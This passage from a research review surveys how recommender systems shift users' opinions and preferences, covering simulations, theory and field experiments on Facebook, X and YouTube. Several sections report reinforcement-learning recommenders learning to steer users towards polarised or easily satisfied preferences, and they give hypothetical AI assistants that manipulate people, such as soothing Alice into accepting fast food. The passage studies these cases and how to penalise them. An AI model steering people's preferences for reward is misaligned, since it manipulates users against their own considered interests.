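Users can also influence one another directly. Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, test their recommender on a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model in which user i has an opinion between −1 and 1 that follows

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − γᵢ − δᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + γᵢ qᵢ(t) + δᵢ dᵢ.

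Here wᵢⱼ is the weight user i gives to user j, qᵢ is the position of the recommended article, and dᵢ is an outside influence or initial opinion.

Suppose two friends give equal weight to their own and each other's opinion, with γ = δ = 0.2. If the recommender permanently raises the position of the articles it shows the first friend by 1, the first friend's opinion eventually rises by 0.35 and the second's by 0.15. A recommender that ignored their influence on each other would predict rises of 0.5 and 0. The total effect is the same in both cases, but with the influence included, 30% of it falls on the second friend, who never saw the articles.

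The recommender of Chandrasekaran and colleagues tries to increase clicks while keeping opinions away from the extremes. It holds its recommendations fixed until opinions have nearly settled, estimates how each user's articles affect everyone's opinions, and then takes a small step in the direction that improves its objective. Theorem 2 (2024) guarantees stable behaviour under these main conditions:

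- If recommendations stay constant, opinions converge exponentially fast to a single steady state, which changes smoothly with the recommendations.
- The chance of a click changes smoothly with the user's opinion and the article's position.
- The recommendations vary enough to reveal who influences whom.
- The step size is below 1/(2L′), where L′ limits how quickly the slope of the objective can change. L′ grows with the square of the greatest effect that recommendations have on settled opinions, so influential recommendations require smaller steps.

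"Stable" here means that the theorem limits how far, on average, the recommendations deviate from the conditions for a local optimum. They need not converge exactly, because some deviation remains however long the system runs. It comes from estimation errors and from the random variation that the recommender adds to learn.

The paper's claim that the method relies only on clicks holds only once the method is running. The platform must first train neural networks to infer opinions from clicks. To collect the training data in the simulation, it shows every user articles with a fixed random position for 100 turns, then asks for their opinion, and repeats this 500 times. On a real platform, this preparation would itself shift people's opinions.

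In a simulation with 15 users, the method reduced the polarisation cost by about 9.3% and increased engagement by about 1.3% compared with a version that ignored social ties. A recommender can increase engagement one user at a time, but friends can make a user's opinion extreme again after the recommender has moderated it.

An objective that rewards engagement too strongly can destabilise the system. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a controller that maximises engagement may cause drastic shifts in opinion. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) derives conditions on the weights in the objective under which the recommender stabilises opinions on several topics. If the reward for engagement is too large, opinions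 can become unstable even though the objective also penalises polarisation.

A simplified version with one person shows how this can happen. Let the cost be p² + q² − a·p·q, where p² penalises extreme opinions, q² penalises extreme content, and −a·p·q rewards agreement between the two. If a = 1, the cost is lowest when p and q are both zero. If a = 3, the cost is −1 at p = q = 1 and −100 at p = q = 10, so without bounds on the scale, raising p and q together keeps lowering the cost. The change occurs at a = 2. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* considers only objectives for which the cost cannot fall without limit in this way.

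### Diversity for each person and for everyone

Even without friends, users affect one another through what is popular. The simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues includes this effect and uses filtered data on 1,021 Amazon customers with 1,448 items and 366 Last.fm listeners with 9,254 artists. It runs in daily steps and retrains the recommender at longer intervals. For each choice, a user either picks from the recommended list, with a probability called the adoption rate, or chooses independently. The independent options, which the simulation updates at each retraining, are 40% items popular with everyone, 40% items from the user's own past and 20% items new to the user.

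The study measures diversity for each individual and for all users together, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose four people each listen to a different genre, and a recommender then leads them all to the same two. Each person now hears two genres instead of one, but the group hears two instead of four. Earlier researchers called this pattern the diversity paradox.

Barlacchi and colleagues similarly found that, by the end of their simulations, users who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied individual consumption, while collective diversity often declined. How much it declined depended on the recommender and the dataset.

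This is compatible with the earlier finding that each user's diversity declined over time, because the decline occurred at every fixed adoption rate. A higher adoption rate mainly changed the level of diversity, not whether it fell over time. A platform that compared heavy and light users of its recommendations on a single day could therefore conclude that recommendations broaden people's tastes, even while both groups' consumption was narrowing.

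## What does a recommender do to preferences when it plans ahead, and which shifts should it avoid?

Most of the recommenders described so far choose items for the response they expect now. They can still change people's preferences, as happened to the viewer who came to prefer comedies, but they don't take later clicks into account. Reinforcement learning instead trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. A recommendation can then increase that total through its effect on the user, even if few people click on it today. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, report that major platforms such as Facebook have begun to adopt such systems. If some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, such a system can earn more reward by moving people towards them.

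### A viewer with two states

Suppose a viewer is either casual or hooked. Casual viewers click on 50% of documentaries and 20% of conspiracy videos. Seeing one conspiracy video makes a viewer hooked for good, and hooked viewers click on 80% of conspiracy videos. A recommender that maximises the next click compares 0.5 with 0.2 and shows a casual viewer documentaries forever. A recommender that maximises clicks over H turns compares

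0.5H with 0.2 + 0.8(H − 1).

Steering the viewer brings as many clicks as not steering over two turns (H = 2), and more over any longer period. Over 100 turns, it brings 79.4 clicks instead of 50. If the designer multiplies the value of a click by a factor g for every turn of delay, steering gives a higher total value whenever g is above 0.5.

The viewer's preferences settle under both recommenders, but in different states. The recommender that plans ahead selects the state that yields the most clicks.

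Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use an example of the same form. Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy content at −100 and each later one at +100, so repeated exposure yields a net gain from the third turn. They also prove a result for users with two states, where the recommender can trigger a change that is certain to happen and cannot be undone (Theorem 1). If the average reward per turn after the change can exceed the best average without it, the optimal recommender will cause the change whenever its planning period is long enough. This is because the recommender loses reward once but gains every turn afterwards. In the click example above, it loses 0.3 clicks once and then gains 0.3 clicks per turn.

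How far ahead a recommender plans affects which kinds of influence are rewarded, but no planning period, however short, rules out all of them. Clickbait attracts clicks now and erodes trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only for the next click shows it every time, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

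### Steering that an algorithm learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this kind of steering user tampering. They define an algorithm as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something other than what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations didn't affect preferences. They used a simulated news service to test whether a standard algorithm learns to do this.

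Each session consists of 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user's preferences p are three click probabilities, one per source. A "strong left" user starts at (0.4, 0.1, 0.1). Whenever the service shows left-wing or right-wing users content from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on content from their own side, up to a probability of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies of social media but simplified it greatly.

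The recommender learned its strategy by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each possible recommendation in each situation. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist content. It then showed them mostly right-wing content, which they rarely clicked, and devoted the second half to left-wing content. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrist users, whom the opposing content did not polarise, it showed centrist content. The same three phases appeared with users whose starting preferences had not occurred in training.

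The detour can bring more clicks overall. Showing the strong left user only left-wing content from the start would bring 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks if the click probability stayed at 40%. If the detour raises that probability to 75%, the last 15 recommendations alone bring 11.25.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared this recommender with a simpler one that picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then repeats the most successful. The simpler one earned similar rewards, and they take this as evidence that safer policies can do about as well. But its random choices also show the opposing side about three times in the first ten recommendations, so it benefits from polarisation too.

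The simulation uses Q-learning instead of the neural-network version that platforms would use, because Q-learning provably converges to the best policy in a problem of this kind. It therefore shows that steering is a good strategy for the recommender when users react as the simulation assumes, and that an algorithm can learn this strategy from clicks alone. It provides no evidence that real users react this way.

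### Planning that nobody intended

A designer could try to prevent steering by making the recommender ignore the future. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports that this safeguard fails when a second learning process operates on top of the first. The paper calls an incentive hidden if an algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and it presents small tests to find out when hidden incentives take effect.

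In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A learner that maximizes only its current reward should always defect, and a basic algorithm did so. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. They did not change the reward or program any learner to consider future rewards. Learners that happened to cooperate earned higher rewards and were copied more often, so cooperation became common in large populations.

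Long-term behaviour can also appear without this selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learning system that gave future rewards no weight still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly received the rewards for cooperating after cooperating (0) and defecting after defecting (−0.5). This made cooperation look better for the current turn than it was.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with several types of user. Seeing a topic in the top position increased users' interest in it, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much that topic interested them. The recommender learned to predict clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users visiting the site changed faster. The additional shift appeared only among recommenders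 with accuracy above 60%.

They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its earlier actions. This largely removed the long-term behaviour in the small tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

If a platform compares several versions of its recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement, it also selects for long-term effects on users. The winning version may be the one that changed its users' preferences most, even if every version maximises only the next click.

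### Estimating and penalising shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a new recommender would change people's preferences before deploying it. Their method has three steps.

1. A neural network learns from past recommendations and choices to estimate each user's current preferences. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, for which they use a rule like softmax.
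2. The network simulates how the same users would choose, and how their preferences would change, under the new recommender.
3. The designer compares the predicted preferences with "safe" ones, meaning preferences that the designer has some reason to trust.

They consider two kinds of safe preferences. One is the initial preference vector p₀. The other, pʳ(t), is what the user's preferences would have become under random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. A recommender trained with the penalty maximises

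q·p(t) + ν₁ q·p₀ + ν₂ q·pʳ(t),

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights, which they set so that all three terms count equally. An item thus scores well if the user likes it now, would have liked it at the outset and would have liked it after random recommendations.

To test this, they simulated users who tend to adopt preferences that are convenient given the content they expect to see. They also made users' choices more predictable in certain regions of the preference space, so that moving users there would pay. The four recommenders achieved these totals per user:

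| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next click, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next click, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, planning ahead produced the most engagement, but with items that the users' initial and natural selves would on balance have disliked. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The high sum in the last row is unsurprising, because this recommender was trained to maximise it.

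These figures assume perfect knowledge of how preferences change. A platform would have to rely on the neural network's estimates, which ranked the penalised and unpenalised long-run recommenders correctly but badly underestimated how far the unpenalised one shifts people. Its total, judged by natural preferences, was estimated at 2.05 but was actually −1.09.

Krueger and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans, and Carroll and colleagues got all their experimental results from simulations in which they specified how users change. Carroll and colleagues explain that testing their metrics requires knowing users' true preferences, which nobody can observe in real people.

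### Low regret when preferences adapt

A recommender that does not know how its users' preferences change has to learn this while changing them. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study how much reward the recommender loses as a result. At each turn, it shows a menu of k items out of n, and the user chooses one. The preference state p gives each item i a score pᵢ, and the user chooses an item from the menu with probability equal to its score divided by the sum of the scores on the menu. The scores depend on the user's memory v, which records each item's share of past choices. The platform's reward for each item can change arbitrarily over time, as advertising prices might.

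No algorithm can guarantee that its regret per turn goes to zero against one natural benchmark, the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if it knows exactly how preferences respond (Theorem 1, 2022). Good results later may require an irreversible early commitment, and the recommender cannot determine in advance which commitment will produce them.

Agarwal and Brown therefore compare the recommender only with mixes of items that it could produce regardless of the user's past choices. Suppose that each menu contains two songs, and that a song's score is a quarter of the other's when it is unfamiliar and four times the other's when it is familiar. If the song is on every menu, listeners choose it 20% of the time when it is unfamiliar and 80% of the time when it is familiar. A mix that gives it half the plays is possible only with listeners who already know it, so the benchmark excludes that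 mix.

In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2023), older choices gradually lose influence. The memory horizon is roughly the number of recent choices that matter. The table gives the main results of both papers for T turns, omitting logarithmic factors and constants.

| Memory horizon | Preference model | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
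| All choices count equally | Smooth | Mixes possible after any history | T^(3/4) |
| Grows like T^c, 0 < c ≤ 1 | Smooth | Mixes possible after any history | T^(1 − c/4) |
| Grows like T^c, 0 < c < 1 | Smooth and scale-bounded | Nearly all mixes | T^(1 − c/2) + T^(1/2 + c/2) |
| Constant | Scale-bounded, with rewards that rarely change | Nearly all mixes | T^(5/6) |
| Constant and very short | Smooth | Mixes possible after any history | Proportional to T, for T up to about n^(log n) |

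In a smooth model, a small change in memory causes only a small change in scores, and every score stays above some minimum λ. The 2022 paper obtained the first result only for models that a recommender can learn from a small range of memories, such as those with low-degree polynomials. A model is scale-bounded if each item's score stays within a constant factor of (1 − λ)vᵢ + λ, so familiarity generally increases liking.

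Except in the last row, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per turn goes to zero, though this can take an extremely long time. The bound for smooth models contains the factor (n/λ)^(3/2), which is about 89,000 with 100 items, menus of five and the lowest permitted λ of 0.05. Even with the most favourable memory, the bound would exceed the total possible reward until about 6 × 10¹⁹ turns.

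In the scale-bounded case, the recommender can get users to choose the most profitable item almost every time. The algorithm for short memories keeps one item on the menu for a long period and fills the other slots with the items the user has chosen least recently. For example, suppose λ is 0.01, menus have two items, and a favoured item makes up 20% of a user's memory. Its score is about 0.21, compared with 0.01 for an item that has dropped out of memory, so the user chooses it 95% of the time. Each choice makes the item more familiar. Regret counts only the platform's rewards, so this algorithm can have low regret and still leave users with much narrower tastes.

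The benchmark in Agarwal and Brown's first paper comes close to including all sufficiently varied mixes if users give every item a high enough score. They also argue that committing to variety makes learning easier, because the platform avoids pushing users into states from which it is hard to bring them back.

### Steering a population without changing anyone

Planning can also make fixed tastes appear to change. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models users who each belong to a hidden type and leave at the first recommendation they dislike. The recommender knows how common each type is and what its members tend to like, and it maximises the expected number of likes.

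In their example, half the users are of each type. Type 1 likes category A with probability 0.95 and category B with probability 0.79. Type 2 likes them with probabilities 0.10 and 0.81. A recommender that maximises the chance that the user likes the next item always shows B, because 80% of new users like it, and gets an average of 4.0 likes per user. The best policy is to show A every time. Almost half of all users leave immediately, but those of type 1 stay so long that the average rises to about 9.6.

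Among the users who remain, the average chance of liking A rises from 52.5% at the first recommendation to 87% at the second and 94% at the third. A platform that tracked only active users might conclude that its recommendations had strengthened their interest in A, although no one's preferences had changed. The gain is also very unequal, since type 2 users now average 0.1 likes instead of 4.3.

Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that for a broad class of cases in which user types differ clearly enough, the best policy eventually recommends the same category forever. At first it chooses categories partly for what a like would reveal about the user's type, but after a finite number of recommendations this information is no longer worth the risk of losing the user. The user's preferences are fixed throughout, so only the recommendations settle.

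### Initial preferences as the baseline

A designer who wants to penalise shifts has to decide what preferences should have been instead, and click rates are not enough to decide this. Suppose the two-state example involved opera instead of conspiracy videos, with a casual listener clicking on 20% of recordings and an experienced one on 80%. The click rates would be the same, but many people would welcome the shift from casual to experienced listener. Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude from a similar comparison that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to identify which influence is acceptable.

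Recent models often assume a baseline without defending it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) use the initial opinion, and Hardt (2026) uses the signal without the platform's influence. Mariano and Frasca (2026) penalise polarisation, which can count against a recommender even if a user held an extreme opinion before joining.

Under the first baseline, the recommender scores every item by the user's initial preferences. Conspiracy videos then remain worth 0.2 per turn however hooked the viewer becomes, so steering a casual viewer towards them is no longer worthwhile. But the recommender would benefit from drawing back a viewer who was hooked at the start and later lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns even if he was about to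 question them.

Updating the baseline regularly would let people change their minds. But if the system has already influenced someone before the update, they may simply ask for more of what it led them to want. Like the moving anchor in Rossi and colleagues' model, a baseline that slowly follows preferences delays drift without limiting it.

This baseline can even reward changing people. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would dislike it once he did. An assistant that judges by his initial ambition would still make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

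To avoid lock-in, Krueger and colleagues often prefer a system with no incentive to change preferences over one with an incentive to preserve them, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments. One way to remove the incentive to change preferences is to reward the system for the engagement that a separate model of the user predicts, instead of actual engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that this model would have to include changes that users make on their own. Otherwise, someone who became interested in politics would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

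### Preferences without the system

The natural baseline allows for such changes. If someone would have become interested in politics anyway, recommending political articles to them does not cause a harmful shift. But nobody can observe how a person would have developed without the system.

Carroll and colleagues (2022) would ideally use as their natural baseline the preferences of someone who could examine all content and had full control over how their own tastes developed. They approximate this with random recommendations, but these influence people too. Under the averaging rule, a viewer who gets random videos from a catalogue with 90% comedies and 10% documentaries moves towards p = (0.9, 0.1), so the baseline would reflect the choices of whoever filled the catalogue. In the reinforcing model of Jiang and colleagues, random recommendations slowly drive interests to extremes.

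Judging a recommender against the preferences people would develop without it is open to a moral objection, even if those preferences could be estimated perfectly, because natural development is not always good for people. Someone might drift into conspiracy theories without any recommender, or never discover an art form they would have loved. Using this standard means giving up the chance to improve on natural preferences.

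Carroll and colleagues reply that they expect little harm when a recommender keeps preferences within the range of natural shifts. A recommender that moves them outside that range needs further investigation but is not automatically bad. The baseline is therefore useful as a warning, although it flags some harmless or beneficial recommenders. It is much less suitable as a strict rule. When Carroll and colleagues (2024) required preferences to develop exactly as they would without the system, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

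### Preferences a person endorses

A third approach is to judge shifts by the preferences people would endorse on reflection. This gives a reason to object to conspiracy videos and welcome opera even when their click rates are identical. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with two sets of preferences. An impulsive "system 1" reacts to the current item, and a forward-looking "system 2" decides whether to visit the platform and, when there is no impulse, whether to stay. The paper treats system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones.

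Let s be the probability that an item triggers the impulse to continue, and c the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more. If system 2 chooses to visit, the session contains on average 1/(1 − c) items that system 2 wants. The impulse adds an average of s/(1 − s) items that it does not want. Suppose a wanted item is worth 2, an unwanted one is worth nothing, and the time spent on either could be worth 1 elsewhere.

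| s | c | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

The second and third rows have similar session lengths, but one visit is almost worthless to the user and the other is very valuable. In the last row, system 2 would not visit at all. If a platform gradually raised s, sessions would lengthen until the user suddenly quit. This can happen even if the platform cares only about users' welfare, because it mistakes longer sessions for greater satisfaction.

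The main difficulty is deciding which of a person's judgements counts as reflective. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Instead, the assistant soothes her worries about health until she is content with fast food and approves of what it did. Her final approval cannot justify the influence that produced it, while her initial self would be horrified. To decide which judgement is reflective, a designer needs either a moral view about health or an estimate of what Alice would have concluded without the assistant. That estimate raises the problem of the natural baseline again.

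Kleinberg and colleagues offer a partial reply. System 2 controls the decision to visit, so return visits contain information that session length does not. They also argue that even a little additional data could help a platform learn which content mainly triggers impulses. This could help with users whose considered preferences are stable, but not with Alice, because the assistant changed hers.

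Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't require choosing between a person's different selves. A system may influence someone only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. The rule would permit a tutor whose lessons the student values both before and after taking them. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, because his original self never wants conspiracy content and his influenced self always does.

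## Do real users drift as the models assume?

Almost all the drift described so far occurred in simulated users programmed to respond in a particular way. Choosing between the models requires knowing whether exposure changes real people's preferences p as well as their clicks, in which direction, how fast, and whether the change reverses when exposure ends. Reversal matters because several models differ only in what they predict after exposure ends.

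| Assumption about the user | While the system keeps showing a topic | Once the topic disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes | Interest stays the same | Interest stays the same |
| Attraction (the averaging rule) | Interest moves towards what appears | The new interest remains |
| Reinforcement | An existing like or dislike grows | The new interest remains |
| Anchoring | Interest moves part of the way and stops | Interest returns to its starting point |
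| Boredom | Interest falls | Interest recovers |

### Why click records are not enough

A platform's logs record responses only to items that the platform itself selected. Suppose a viewer with fixed tastes clicks on 40% of the comedies and 60% of the documentaries they are shown. While the recommender shows both equally often, 60% of the viewer's clicks go to documentaries. Once it has learned the difference and shows documentaries nine times out of ten, their share of clicks rises to 93%. In the log, this rise could be mistaken for a growing preference for documentaries.

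Dividing clicks by showings corrects this error, since the viewer still clicks on 60% of the documentaries. But the click rate per showing also rises as the recommender learns which documentaries suit the viewer. The Facebook demotion experiment had a related problem, because fewer showings produce fewer clicks whether or not interest fades. People's tastes also change with age, the season, their friends and the news, so even a real change in p may not be caused by the recommendations.

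Nguyen (2014), a study of MovieLens, shows how much researchers can learn from records alone. The researchers left out each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had suggested those films to learn the user's taste. They also left out the following three months, when people might still be rating films they had seen before joining. They divided the rest of each history into blocks of ten ratings and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films were. Then they compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who had never taken any.

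Nguyen's *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014) found that both the recommendations and the films people rated became narrower over time. But users who took recommendations narrowed less than those who ignored them, and they rated films more positively. Nguyen concludes that narrowing is a natural part of developing preferences and that recommenders can help people keep some variety.

Narrowing also occurred among people who ignored the recommendations, which suggests that the feedback loop does not cause all of it. The difference between the groups is harder to interpret because users chose whether to follow recommendations, and adventurous viewers may be more willing to do so. The study also measured which films people watched and rated, not whether they had come to like different films. It left out the first months, when the recommender would have influenced users' tastes least. In 2026,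 Barlacchi and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations whose users chose by fixed rules, so the pattern alone is not enough to show that tastes changed.

### Less like-minded content on Facebook

When users are randomly assigned to different feeds, other causes of changing taste affect all groups alike. During the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta ran such experiments on its platforms Facebook and Instagram. In one, Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People then spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a research institute at George Washington University. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues note in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*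 (2026) that the change had no detectable effect on users' polarisation or political attitudes.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, changed the content more directly. In a study of 23,377 users, they spent three months demoting everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The share from opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and neutral sources made up the rest.

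None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably. They included ideological extremity, views on issues and affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. None of the 272 subgroup effects they tested was statistically significant.

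A rough calculation, not from the paper, shows what this means for the averaging rule. If a like-minded post scores 1, a neutral post 0 and an opposing post −1, the average post scores 0.33 in the control group and 0.08 in the treatment group. If people fully adopted the average position of their feed and nothing else influenced them, the treatment would eventually move their opinions by 0.25. Assuming opinions have a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale, the largest effect consistent with the data is 0.06, or about a quarter of that shift.

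This bound is consistent with two very different users. A user with an anchor could have moved a small distance in the first weeks and would never move further. A user without one could be moving 2% of the remaining distance towards the feed each week, which would cover almost 90% of the original distance in two years. Three months of data rule out fast attraction to the feed but cannot distinguish a strong anchor from slow drift.

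Treated users saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely than the control group to engage with the ones they did see. The rate rose by 0.04 standard deviations for clicks and likes and by 0.13 for comments and reshares. Simple reinforcement predicts the opposite. If each showing strengthens an existing interest, users who see fewer like-minded posts should become less interested in them. Boredom could explain the increase, since rarer posts would feel fresher. The ranking could explain it equally well, if the demotion mostly removed the like-minded posts that users liked least. Both explanations also fit the lower engagement rate with opposing posts, which had become more common.

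### Switching the algorithm on and off

Most of the users in those experiments had already been using an algorithmic feed, but Gauthier and colleagues also studied people who had not. In 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Before the experiment, 24% had been using the chronological feed, so the assignment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

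The table shows effects in standard deviations, relative to similar users who kept their old feed. For political views and accounts followed, a positive number means a conservative shift.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
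| Conservative accounts followed | +0.17 | +0.01 |

Only the three nonzero effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. The shift in views was small but visible in answers to individual questions. For example, 25% of the people switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

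This result supports the assumption that a working recommender can change people's opinions as well as their clicks. X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from about 15% to 17%, and opinions moved in the same direction. The change seemed to come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. However, the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably. Biased assimilation correctly predicts that people who already like the content respond more. It also predicts that people who dislike it move away, but there is no clear sign that Democrats did.

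Opinions about current events changed within weeks, while attachment to a party did not. These results contradict most of the models, which give every entry of p the same step size. Feelings about the parties can still change, however. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes and changed their ranking in real time. The reranking affected affective polarisation in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign. The kind of content may therefore matter more than whether an algorithm selects it. The experiment was too short to establish how long such an effect lasts.

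### Changed opinions or changed subscriptions

Switching the algorithm off did not undo the effect of having it on. The estimate for political views was +0.02, and its reported significance level implies that a shift back of more than about 0.03 is unlikely. One explanation is that the algorithm had permanently changed people's opinions. Another is that opinions depend on what people are currently reading, and that their reading had not changed much.

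Gauthier and colleagues found evidence that reading habits persist. People who had been switched to the algorithm followed more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so these choices keep supplying similar content after the algorithm is gone. In the chronological feeds that participants saw, or would have seen, at the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for users who had been switched to the algorithm than for those who had not. This estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5) because only 599 participants in the whole study recorded their feeds at the end. But it is larger than the roughly 3 points by which the algorithm itself raised the share of conservative posts.

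To represent this, a model needs a list of followed accounts in addition to p. The list stays the same until the user edits it, so it can preserve the effect of recommendations even if p would otherwise return to its starting point. An anchored user whose list has changed would keep the new opinion for as long as the list supplied the content, and would look to an observer like a user with no anchor.

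People may also have followed new accounts without changing their tastes, because the algorithm may have shown them accounts they would always have liked. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the algorithm increased posts from liberal activists slightly more than posts from conservative ones (3.1 versus 2.8 percentage points), yet people did not follow more liberal accounts.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by switching the algorithm off for all users and, for a random half, restoring the accounts they followed before they had it. If opinions moved back only in that half, the newer follows had been sustaining the change. Existing evidence comes from experiments in which people deactivated their accounts, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation.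 This suggests that opinions can partly return once all the content stops, as anchoring predicts.

The comparison between switching the algorithm on and switching it off also involves different people, because nobody in the experiment did both. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more active on X than the rest. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of it.

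### Half an hour of slanted videos

Researchers can rarely control what content a real platform offers at every step, so Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In three of their four experiments, participants first saw a seed video about gun control or the minimum wage. They then chose up to four more videos, each time from four recommendations that the researchers took from YouTube's own network. A balanced system offered two videos from each side of the debate, while a slanted system offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and the four experiments had 8,883 participants in total.

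The slanted system would produce a filter bubble even for a viewer with no preferences. If someone picks at random, the chance that the kth choice is on the same side as the seed is

½ + ½ (½)ᵏ,

which gives 75%, 62.5%, 56% and 53% for the four choices. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced system. The paper also puts the difference for random choices at about 12 percentage points. Among real participants, liberals chose 6 points more liberal videos under the slanted system, and conservatives 12 points fewer. The changed supply was enough to explain shifts of this size.

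Attitudes hardly changed. Liu and colleagues measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and their tests could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04 between the two systems. They found significant effects in only one of the three experiments, where attitudes shifted by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

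The balanced system also provides a direct test of reinforcement. Moderates received a liberal or a conservative seed video at random, then chose from equal numbers of videos from both sides. If watching a video had strengthened the taste for its side, the two groups' later choices would have differed, but there was no measurable difference. Under the slanted system, where the seed also determined the mix of videos on offer, their choices differed substantially.

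The test of attitudes is fairly weak. A difference of 12 percentage points over four choices amounts to about half a video. Under the averaging rule, with stances of 0 and 1, half a video moves the attitude by about α/2. With α = 0.08 per video, close to the 0.1 in the earlier examples, the expected effect would be only 0.04, which is at the limit of what these experiments could detect.

Opposite seeds create a larger difference in content. Under the slanted system, the difference is about two videos, the seed itself and almost one more among the later choices. Liu and colleagues report that the seed shifted moderates' attitudes by two to three times the smallest difference they could detect between the systems, or roughly 0.04 to 0.12. This would correspond to an α of 0.02 to 0.06 per video.

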